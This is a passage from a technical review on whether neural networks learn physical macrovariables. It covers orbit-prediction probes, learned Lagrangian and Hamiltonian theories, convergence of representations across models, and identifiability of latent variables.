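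a = −1/(2E) and b = L/√(−2E).

For E = −0.5 and L = 0.8, the formulas give a = 1 and b = 0.8. They can also be inverted, so a and b are a reparametrization of E and L. The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector has length 0.6 and the same direction at all three points. Its direction is independent of E and L, so it is a third conserved quantity. AI Poincaré also counted three for a planet orbiting a star.

The long-context network had therefore learned real macrovariables. It was trained only to predict positions, unlike the programs that search for conserved quantities directly. Liu and colleagues underrate this result when they describe such a network as effectively memorizing its training data.

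Conserved quantities are useful to a network with a long context because it can estimate them from many positions. Suppose each position has an error of 0.01. A velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart then has an error of about 0.07, while a fit to 100 positions averages out much of the noise. This probably explains why the long context gave better predictions.

The force is more useful to a network that receives only two positions. In the example, the planet is at (0.290, −0.365) shortly before its closest approach and at (0.400, 0) one time step of 0.2 later. Continuing in a straight line for another step would take it to (0.510, 0.365). The force of 6.25, multiplied by the square of the time step, moves this prediction 0.25 towards the star, to (0.260, 0.365). The true position is (0.290, 0.365), so including the force removes most of the error in the straight-line prediction.

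This also makes the high R² for force less surprising. The next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one, is roughly the force times a constant. A linear probe can compute this sum if the network's activations encode all three positions linearly. The approximation is poor close to the star, so it probably doesn't explain the whole score of 0.999.

Both results depend on the simulated data, as SciNet's heliocentric angles did. Two positions are enough only because every star had the same mass. A heavier star bends the path more, and two points aren't enough to determine how much. The stars simulated by Vafa and colleagues ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a network would need at least a third position. The ellipse parameters are constant only for a single planet. If a second planet pulled on the first, the parameters would drift, but the law of force between any two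 bodies would stay the same.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) offers some support from simulations of three bodies. Building in energy conservation made long predictions stable. Representing the strength of gravity separately let the network respond correctly when gravity became repulsive, although it had trained only on attraction. Ellipse parameters would be useless for bodies that repel each other, because they don't follow ellipses. But the designers had made the force proportional to the strength of gravity, so reversing the sign of one automatically reversed the other. The test was also lenient, because a prediction only had to be closer to the repulsive motion than to the attractive one.

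### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that the inductive-bias probe changes the network it is meant to test. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network. On orbits outside the training range, the linear probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to recover with a linear probe.

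Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the network's deeper layers encoded the planet's speed and distance less clearly, while the encoding of mass was unaffected. They attribute the decline to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1, whereas the original training data covered a wide range.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it did. In a simulation of a supernova, the networks had failed to learn the dynamics, and linear probes for the energy had correlations of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the network learned the energy from the new labels.

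These results suggest that a network can fail after fine-tuning and still represent the force, but they don't show that the network had learned Newton's law. Over one revolution of the orbit in the table, 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.985, so a correlation of 0.91 can't distinguish an inverse-square law from a 1/r law. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe contains 1/r², but also a term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The R² of 0.999 for Liu and colleagues' short-context network is much stronger evidence for an inverse-square law.

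A linear probe tests whether the force can be read from the network's activations, while the inductive-bias probe comes closer to testing whether the network uses the force in new tasks.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and looked for other ways to improve the transformer. They fine-tuned their networks with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random directions. The plain transformer scored only 0.337, even though the force always points at the star, so predicting its direction requires no knowledge of masses or the inverse-square law. The score rose to 0.544 when they gave the network positions relative to the star and added a training goal that linked each body's movement to changes in the network's activations.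 These results come from a single pretraining run, and Internò and colleagues' objection to full fine-tuning applies to them too.

In another experiment, Christou and colleagues trained the transformer to report the planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Across five runs, this reduced the average squared error of long predictions from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances), and every run improved. But the evidence that conservation caused the improvement is weak, because the network did better than one trained to report a quantity that isn't conserved in only three of the five runs.

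A model can also predict positions more accurately while conserving angular momentum less well. When Christou and colleagues added a component that calculates with distances and relative motions between bodies, the position error fell to less than a third of its previous value, but the drift in angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61 on their scale.

### Discovery with a list of answers

Liu and colleagues trained their probes on the true values of force, a, b and other textbook quantities, and reported the best score from any layer. They acknowledge that this method requires knowing what to look for.

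A researcher who knew the right quantity could still have missed it by probing for a different function of it. The simulated orbits' semi-major axes, a, were spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. If a network stored only a, a linear probe for the energy, −1/(2a), would have an R² of 0.88, even though a determines the energy exactly. The difference between 0.88 and 0.998 could therefore come from the researcher's choice of formula rather than from information missing from the network.

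The comparison between context lengths is more informative than any single score. When the same probes were applied to networks trained on the same kind of data, they left about 0.1% of the variance in force unexplained for the short-context network and about 10% for the long-context one. They recovered the ellipse parameters better from the long-context network. The probes' flexibility can't easily explain this reversal. It shows that two networks trained for the same goal can differ in which variables they represent best because one has a longer context, which is evidence against either set of variables being observer-independent.

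Bao looked for combinations of a network's activations that stay constant while a pendulum swings. Researchers could search the long-context network the same way, without a list of possible answers. They would not need to know about ellipses, but they would still have to decide that constants are worth finding. Lemos and colleagues also avoided a list by running symbolic regression on one part of their network, which was possible only because they had designed that part to represent a force.

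In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) proposes a standard for understanding that doesn't depend on familiar variables. A system understands some property of its target if its internal model tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it compresses the data and predicts better than chance. Listing a hundred positions in a plane takes 200 numbers, but a, b, the direction of the long axis and the planet's current place on the orbit take four. By this standard, the long-context network understands its simulated orbits to a considerable degree, whether or not anyone can name its variables.

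Freeborn also suggests that neural networks usually have a "fractured" understanding, in which their variables don't match the natural ones and they rely on many locally successful rules instead of a few general principles. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues fits this description well. The networks of Liu and colleagues fit it less well because their activations closely match textbook variables, but Liu and colleagues chose continuous coordinates, training noise and context lengths with those variables in mind.

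## Whether independently trained models agree

Liu and colleagues' networks represented different variables of the same orbits because they could use different numbers of past positions. Networks with identical designs might also learn different theories if they start from different random values. Fu, Liu and Tegmark tested this on mechanics problems in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025). Other researchers have compared large models that differ in design, training data and type of input.

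### One function and 172 terms

In a Lagrangian network, a fixed formula turns the learned function into an acceleration. Fu and colleagues' network, MASS, also learns this formula. It takes a position x and a velocity y and outputs a number S(x, y). It then multiplies each of the four quantities x, y, S_x and S_y, where subscripts mark derivatives, by up to two factors from a list of six: S_xx, S_yy, S_xy and their inverses. This gives 4 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 36 = 172 terms. A final layer learns each term's weight in the acceleration dy/dt, and a penalty favors using few terms.

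The terms are enough to write both Hamilton's and Lagrange's formulas. Hamilton's formula is dy/dt = −S_x, where S is the energy. Lagrange's formula is dy/dt = (S_x − S_xy y) / S_yy, where S is the Lagrangian.

For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the correct equation is dy/dt = −x. Since x is one of the 172 terms, a single term would have been enough. The trained network predicted the motion well but used 42 significant terms, which together made up 99% of the final layer's weight.

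There are so many terms because many of them are equal. If S is the energy ½x² + ½y², then Sₓ is x, while Sₓₓ, S_yy and their inverses are all 1. Multiplying x or Sₓ by any of these factors changes nothing, so 42 of the 172 terms equal x. The match with the network's 42 terms is a coincidence, because its S was a different function. The data can't determine how to divide the answer among equal terms.

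### What the networks had in common

Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four systems: the spring, a pendulum, a body under gravity in one dimension, and a spring whose mass moves at close to the speed of light. The networks for each system differed only in their random starting values, yet they weighted the terms very differently. Some of their functions S had elliptical level curves, as the energy of a spring does, while others had hyperbolic or nearly straight ones.

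To look for a common theory, Fu and colleagues recorded each network's 172 weighted terms for 512 states and used PCA to find the combination that varied most. This combination accounted for more than 80% of the variance in 75% to 96% of the networks, depending on the system. The combinations were also strongly correlated across most networks. Fu and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the same underlying theory.

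Correlation between the networks' main components is weaker evidence of a shared theory than it appears, because the weighted terms always add up to the predicted acceleration. Accurate networks therefore have the same total whatever their theories are. Suppose one network uses only the term −x, and another uses −Sₓ with S as the energy. The main component is proportional to x in both, so the correlation is perfect, although the first network doesn't use S. An appendix to the paper reports that the shared component mostly corresponds to the true acceleration in these four systems, so the networks agreed mainly on the values they were all trained to predict.

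### From Hamiltonian to Lagrangian theories

In a larger experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on a growing set of systems. Each system had its own function S, but all of them shared the final layer, so the same formula had to work for every system. The number of significant terms fell as the researchers added systems. In one network, the number of terms used for the spring dropped from 20 to 6.

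They classified each theory by fitting S with c₁T + c₂V, where T is the kinetic energy and V the potential energy. They called a theory Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. More than 90% of the networks learned Hamiltonian theories when trained on the spring alone or with the pendulum. Lagrangian theories became more common from the third system on.

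For the first three systems, we can infer little about the theory from the sign of a coefficient. Their kinetic energy is ½y², so the acceleration is the negative slope of V. This acceleration is Sₓ/S_yy for the Lagrangian ½y² − V and −Sₓ/S_yy for the energy ½y² + V. Both quotients are on the list, and a network can switch between the theories by reversing the sign of a weight. The early preference for energy must therefore come from the training procedure, not the data.

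The choice of inputs starts to matter with the fast-moving spring. If the speed of light is 1, the spring's acceleration at position x and velocity y is −x(1 − y²)^(3/2), or −0.512x at a speed of 0.6. The network received velocity instead of momentum, which is 0.75 at this speed, so applying Hamilton's formula to the energy, 1/√(1 − y²) + ½x², would give −x, almost twice the correct value. The Lagrangian −√(1 − y²) − ½x² gives the correct −0.512x. Cranmer and colleagues had found the same difference with a fast-moving particle. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates makes the shift "not extremely surprising", but that choice can't explain why the shift began with the third system, gravity, where velocity and momentum are equal for a unit mass.

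The list of terms also put energy at a disadvantage. A network can use energy with velocities if it relies only on conservation, as in Schmidt and Lipson's score. A constant S implies

dy/dt = −y Sₓ/S_y.

For the fast-moving spring at a speed of 0.6, S_y is 1.17, and the formula correctly gives −0.6x/1.17 = −0.512x. But none of the 172 terms divides by S_y, so this theory was not available.

Assuming a single scalar function barely restricts the model in one dimension. Any acceleration a(x, y) can be written as −Sₓ if S is minus the integral of a over x. For the fast-moving spring, S = ½x²(1 − y²)^(3/2) gives the exact acceleration, although it is neither the energy nor the Lagrangian. Hamilton's other equation, dx/dt = S_y, would rule it out, but the training loss covered only the acceleration. This function is therefore a third description of mechanics, at least for motion in one dimension,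 although Fu and colleagues suggest that their space of theories contains none.

They also measured how well the networks' terms could reproduce each textbook formula:

| System | R² with Lagrange's formula | R² with Hamilton's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| Synthetic system α | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic system β | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

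The double pendulum is the most informative case. It has two accelerations, and one function S can't usually supply both through −Sₓ. Assuming a single function is therefore a real restriction here, and Lagrange's formula fits much better. This is good evidence that networks given velocities, one function and these terms tend towards Lagrange's formula, but not that they would with other inputs or a different list of terms. Even the order of training mattered, as the networks relied more on terms containing Sₓ and y when Fu and colleagues started with the harder systems.

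### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Large models have thousands of latent variables and no short list of terms, so researchers compare them by how they arrange a common set of inputs. One measure is *mutual nearest-neighbor overlap*. For each input i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbors according to one model's latent variables, and B(i) its k nearest neighbors according to the other's. The score is the average of

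(number of inputs in both A(i) and B(i)) / k.

The average fraction of nearest neighbors that two models share is 1 if every input has the same k nearest neighbors in both models. For unrelated models, it is about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The score can be 1 even when two models store different variables, and it can drop when their variables differ only in units. Suppose one model stores a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω. If another stores θ + ω and θ − ω, every distance in the second is √2 times as large as in the first, so the neighborhoods are identical and the score is 1. If the second model instead stores θ and 10ω, many neighborhoods change and the score drops.

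*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to 78 image models with different designs, training goals and data. The models that did better on a range of visual tasks also resembled one another more. The paper then compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models resembled the image models more, despite having trained only on text.

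Huh and colleagues hypothesize that independently trained networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. This is close to the convergence part of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. They propose that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find them, and that training favors the simplest ones.

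They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which each event has exactly one picture and one description. Some models learn to recognize which observations occur close together in time. For an ideal model of this kind, the similarity of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If two events would occur together in 1% of cases by chance but actually do so in 2%, their similarity is log 2, or 0.69. The pictures and the descriptions occur together exactly as often as the events do, so both models learn the same similarities.

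Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and many pictures fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The highest alignment score between language and image models was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

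*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures are not enough to establish what they represent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to, and that alignment scores depend on both the models and the inputs used to compare them.

### Correcting for size and chance

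Some measures also give higher scores to larger models even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is width, the number of latent variables in a layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one layer with those in another. In a very wide layer of random numbers, every input is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to all others, so two such layers have almost the same pattern of similarities. For two independent random layers of width d, tested on n inputs, CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real layers are less random, but width still biases their scores upward.

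The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so more pairs of layers mean more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both by shuffling. They paired the pictures with the wrong captions 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

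(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. An original score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They conclude that the trend towards a shared global geometry largely disappears, although some correlation remains. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refutes it, since a shared geometry would imply shared neighborhoods but not the reverse.

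Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighborhoods agree in detail. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%. A picture of a car may have no closer match than some other vehicle, so two models can have the same neighbors simply because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million pictures, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they counted the closest 1% as neighbors, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures. Agreement at this level means that both models put cars near other cars, but they may still differ on which cars are most alike.

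In the large collections, pairs of models of the same type did much better, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger number of pictures alone doesn't make the measure fail. But one of these pairs was a smaller and a larger version of the language model OpenLLaMA, which makes it a very weak test of whether independently trained models agree.

Agreement between language and image models rose with caption length only up to 100 to 250 words, and it remained below the agreement between two image models. The finding that better language models resemble image models more held only partly for recent models. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity leveled off as ability increased.

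These results matter for macrovariables because energy and temperature are precise quantities rather than categories. Two models could both group hot gases together without having similar temperature scales.

### Models of molecules and materials

Physics and chemistry offer a test with clearer answers than pictures and captions do. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others take a molecule as a string of letters or a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The comparison also included language models trained on internet text.

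On the OMat24 materials collection, models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the most accurate one. The main measure was a variant of nearest-neighbor overlap, the kind of measure that held up in Gröger and colleagues' study. Edamadaka and colleagues compared only each model's last hidden layer, so a search for the best layers didn't inflate the scores. The evidence for a similar trend in small molecules is weaker, because they measured it with a global score on only 1,000 molecules, and model width could affect that score.

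The inputs determined whether training data or architecture had more effect on how similar two models were. On familiar materials, training data had more effect. For example, models with the eSEN architecture trained on OMat24 were closer to models with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on another dataset. The less accurate models differed from one another in many ways.

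The pattern reversed for OMol25, a collection of large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data. The models grouped by architecture, and nearly all of them predicted poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on a representation that lacks important features of these molecules. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that they are correct.

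Accurate models may agree only because they are trained to predict the same energies. A small final step computes the energy from the last hidden layer, so that layer is likely to contain similar information in each model. The shared component in Fu and colleagues' networks had a similar origin.

The models that receive strings are a better test of agreement because they didn't train on energies. They still showed some similarity to the models that receive atomic positions, with scores higher than any between language and image models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the small molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string, which lists the atoms and bonds, nearly determines the positions.

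Protein models that receive sequences were almost twice as similar to those that receive structures as the best pairs of models for small molecules were to each other. But two of the four structure models, ESM3 and ProstT5, are part of systems that were also trained on sequences, which may have raised the similarity scores.

### The same galaxies in two surveys

The strongest challenge to the usefulness of such scores comes from astronomy. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) gave 36 models images of galaxies from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. They compared the models' representations of these images with representations of the same galaxies based on data from other instruments, including infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope. When the other data were also images, the same model processed both sets, so these comparisons test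 a change of sensor, not independent training. When the other data were spectra, the representations came from a separate model.

All 139 comparisons showed more neighborhood agreement than chance would produce, after a correction for the search over layers. Larger models did not agree more than smaller ones.

The researchers then tested whether the agreement extended to physical properties. They fitted a linear probe for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, on the representations from one telescope and applied it, without refitting, to those from the other. Within one survey, the average R² was 0.50. Across surveys, R² was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43, although all of them had significant neighborhood agreement. A negative R² means the probe did worse than predicting the average redshift for every galaxy. Models with more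 agreement did not do better on redshift, color, brightness, mass or star formation rate.

Duraphe and colleagues also compared a layer chosen for how well it matched galaxies across surveys with one chosen for predicting a physical quantity. The layer chosen for matching predicted the quantity less well in all eight comparisons, with an R² lower by 0.06 to 3.62.

The paper's title somewhat overstates these results. A linear probe is very sensitive to shifts. If infrared images moved all the predicted redshifts up by 1.4 standard deviations, an R² of 0.50 would become −1.43, even if the predictions still ranked the galaxies as well as before. Refitting a single constant would correct this. Duraphe and colleagues say they deliberately tested the stricter question of whether a probe transfers unchanged. Their results show that neighborhood agreement doesn't guarantee such transfer, but they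 don't show that the representations from the two telescopes contain different physics.

In a more informative control, the researchers removed the linear effects of brightness, color and redshift from the representations, and most of the neighborhood agreement remained. The two sets of representations must therefore share something else. This could be physically important, such as a galaxy's shape, or it could be the galaxy's orientation on the sky, which is the same in both images but gives little information about the galaxy itself.

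### What shared data, simulators and labels do

Agreement among many models is persuasive only if they could have made different mistakes. Statistics offers a rough guide. If N measurements have errors with a pairwise correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 59 measurements and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2. Adding more measurements of the same kind can't raise it above 2. Nobody has measured ρ for the models in these studies, but there are good reasons to think that it is high.

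Fu and colleagues trained all their networks on the same simulated data, with the same goal and 172 terms. The networks' agreement can rule out that the result came from a lucky starting value, but not that it came from an assumption they all shared.

Language and image models are less independent than they seem. One type trains on text and the other on pictures, but people took the pictures, chose which ones to publish and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising given how much internet data the models share. This agreement may reflect how people divide up the world, which is the explanation a test of observer-independence is supposed to rule out.

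In Edamadaka and colleagues' list of models of matter, 30 of the 34 trained models that receive atomic positions were trained on at least one of three materials datasets: OMat24, MPTrj and sAlex. The energies in all three datasets come from simulations, not measurements, and the simulations use the same approximation to quantum mechanics, PBE. PBE usually overestimates the size of crystals slightly. Models trained on these datasets will therefore tend to agree on the wrong size, and they will agree more closely as they reproduce their training data more accurately.

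The most notable exception is MACE-OFF, a group of models that predicted the energies of small molecules well but had representations unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF is too specialized, and it does perform worse on a more varied set of molecules. But it was also trained on a different dataset, whose energies were calculated with a different approximation. The comparison therefore can't show whether its representations differ because they are poor or because they were learned from different data.

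Designers also chose the energy labels, so agreement on energy among models trained to predict it is weak evidence. The similarity between string models and models that receive atomic positions is stronger evidence, because it can't come from shared energy labels or from the errors of PBE. It could still come from composition, since two molecules with the same numbers of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms look alike in almost any description. Researchers could rule out this explanation by comparing only isomers, which contain the same atoms in different arrangements. QM9, the collection of small molecules used in the study, contains more than 6,000 isomers with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂.

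## How far data alone can fix a variable, and how the cases compare

Even learners that shared no labels, simulators or designers could agree only on what their data determine. A quantity is *identifiable* if no other value of it would produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give a simple example of quantities that are not identifiable in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports only whether the number is positive. The share of positive results depends only on μ/σ, so no number of reports can distinguish μ = 1 and σ = 2 from μ = 2 and σ = 4.

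### Independent latents and the rotated bell curve

Networks such as SciNet favor latent variables that are statistically independent, but independence doesn't make latents identifiable. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45° gives

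a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which have the same joint density and are therefore independent too. A network that stores a and b, with a decoder that first rotates them back, fits the data exactly as well as one that stores z₁ and z₂.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of them and leave their joint distribution unchanged. The proof transforms each latent to follow a bell curve, rotates the result and reverses the transformation.

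For example, suppose the rescaled spring constant k and damping factor d in SciNet's pendulum experiment are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If k is 0.5 and d is 0, they lie at the 75th and 50th percentiles, which correspond to 0.674 and 0 on a standard bell curve. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.477 and −0.477, at the 68th and 32nd percentiles, or 0.37 and −0.37 on the original scale. Each new number depends on both k and d, yet the new pair is independent and has the same distribution as the old one. Requiring independent latents therefore rules out the plain sum and difference of k and d, but not these nonlinear mixtures, which a neural network can also compute. Because the mixtures are invertible, they don't change the number of latents a network needs.

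Locatello and colleagues conclude that separating the latents requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The assumptions built into the model must select one solution, and that solution must be correct for the kind of data used. They accept that real data may have a structure that suitable model assumptions can exploit.

They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of images, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. One of the methods uses the same kind of weighted penalty as SciNet. The random starts and penalty strengths seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good networks without knowing the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on other collections. So when an experimenter selects the run with the most recognizable latents, part of the result comes from the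 experimenter's prior knowledge of the factors.

### What time, environments and interventions add

One way to rule out rotated latents is to use the order of the data in time. Suppose successive values of z₁ have a correlation of 0.9, while those of z₂ have a correlation of 0.1. At any one moment the rotated latents a and b are uncorrelated, but a has a correlation of −0.4 with the previous value of b. A learner that requires the latents to be independent of each other across time can therefore reject a and b.

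Data from a second environment can have the same effect. If the variance of z₁ rises to 4 while that of z₂ stays at 1, a and b become correlated (−0.6), but z₁ and z₂ remain independent. In the pendulum experiment, a physicist could create such an environment by using a more varied set of springs with the same dampers.

Experimenters can also intervene on the latents directly. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proved that interventions can identify latents without assumptions about their distribution or independence. The table combines its results with those that Hyvärinen and colleagues review.

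| Added information | Main conditions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Data are weighted sums of the latents | independent latents that don't follow bell curves | order, sign and scale |
| Time | independent latents with enough dependence on their own past, and far enough from bell curves | order, and a monotonic function of each latent |
| Several known environments | independent latents whose distributions change enough between environments | order, and a function of each latent, which in the simplest models is its square |
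| Perfect interventions | the experimenter sets latents to chosen values | order and scale |
| Imperfect interventions | the experimenter changes latents without fully controlling them | mixtures with a few other latents |

The number of interventions also matters. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that identifying latents up to order and scale requires at least one intervention on each. According to *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024), one perfect intervention per latent is enough when the data are weighted sums of the latents. For more general data, the paper's proof uses two per latent, plus data from the undisturbed system.

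No such theorem uniquely identifies the textbook variable in its textbook units. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that some ambiguity remains unless the learner has more direct supervision. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) likewise states that identifiability typically holds only up to a class of equivalent solutions, which depends on the available interventions.

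The results for time and environments assume independent latents, so they suit parameters better than state variables. For example, a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω are not independent over time, because in small swings the velocity at one moment determines the angle a quarter of a period later.

Interventions could help here. A sharp tap on the bob immediately changes ω but not θ. A variable that no tap immediately changes must be a function of θ alone, so taps can identify the angle up to a reparametrization. They can't identify ω in the same way, because every tap changes ω + θ by the same amount as ω. To rule out such mixtures, an experimenter would have to change the angle without changing the velocity, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a laboratory.

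### A test with real light

The guarantees typically assume unlimited data, and some assume noiseless measurements. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a tunnel with a colored light source, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. The methods had to recover five settings that the researchers controlled: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

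*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) introduced a method with a proof that the latent variables are identifiable up to order and scale. Gamella and colleagues tested it on 60,000 real images from six environments, and the average correlation between its latents and the true settings was 0.285. When they replaced the real images with noise-free simulated ones, the correlation rose to 0.891, which suggests that noise in the images caused much of the failure.

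A method that uses time and known interventions failed on both kinds of images, with an average R² of 0.092 for the real ones and 0.120 for the simulated ones. A third method compares several sensors that respond to the same setting. It recovered the colors but not the angles, even though one sensor measured each angle almost perfectly. An ordinary network trained on the correct settings recovered all five, so the images contained the necessary information.

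The optics may explain part of the difficulty with the angles. The amount of light that passes through both filters depends on the difference between their angles, so the difference is a sufficient macrovariable for predicting brightness. The individual angles are visible mainly in a halo of reflections at the edge of the image. A learner that stored only the difference would keep what most of the image depends on but still fail the test.

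### When one learner's variable must be contained in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two learners that already make the same predictions. They ask when one learner can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent the other uses. The learners observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas. A latent Λ is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

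mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ),

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Mediation means that X₁ provides no further information about X₂ once Λ is known. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

If the first learner's latent Λ is natural, it is a function of every latent M that mediates between X₁ and X₂. In the exact case, Λ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Λ is therefore independent of itself given M, which is possible only if each value of M allows only one value of Λ.

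The converse also holds. The second learner could use X₁ as its latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or it could use X₂. A mediating latent that is a function of every possible alternative must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so it is redundant. If both learners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are reparametrizations of each other. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer E to E², or θ and ω to their mixtures u and v.

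The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first had more heads or more tails, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

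Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. At room temperature, a cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, whose speeds determine the temperature to within about 0.05 K. With 100 molecules, the typical error would be about 24 K, so redundancy would fail for such a small region. Mediation requires the regions to be far enough apart that, given the temperature, their molecules move independently.

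A conserved quantity can be a natural latent between a system's states at two times. In Zhang and Walker's oscillator experiment, the paired states shared only their energy, so energy satisfies both conditions exactly. If the time between the states had been fixed and known instead of random, each state would have determined the other, and the natural latent would have been the full state. The natural latent therefore depends on how an experimenter divides and samples the world.

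### Agreement as a premise

The theorem assumes that the learners assign the same probabilities to the same observations and divide them into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. This agreement is a large part of what a test of convergence should establish. Learners with different sensors may have no such parts in common, and learners with different goals may never try to predict the same things.

The theorem also guarantees only that one latent is a function of the other. A learner that memorized the velocity of every molecule would meet this condition, because the velocities determine the temperature. But it might never compute the temperature, and a linear probe might not find it. For a single orbit, both the force on the planet and the shape of the ellipse are functions of the full state, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them a network will represent.

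Wentworth and Lorell discuss the gas informally and report no physical measurement of the two conditions. None of the nine cases below includes a test of both. Koch-Janusz and Ringel came close to such a test when they maximized the information that a block of spins carries about its surroundings, but high information doesn't guarantee either condition.

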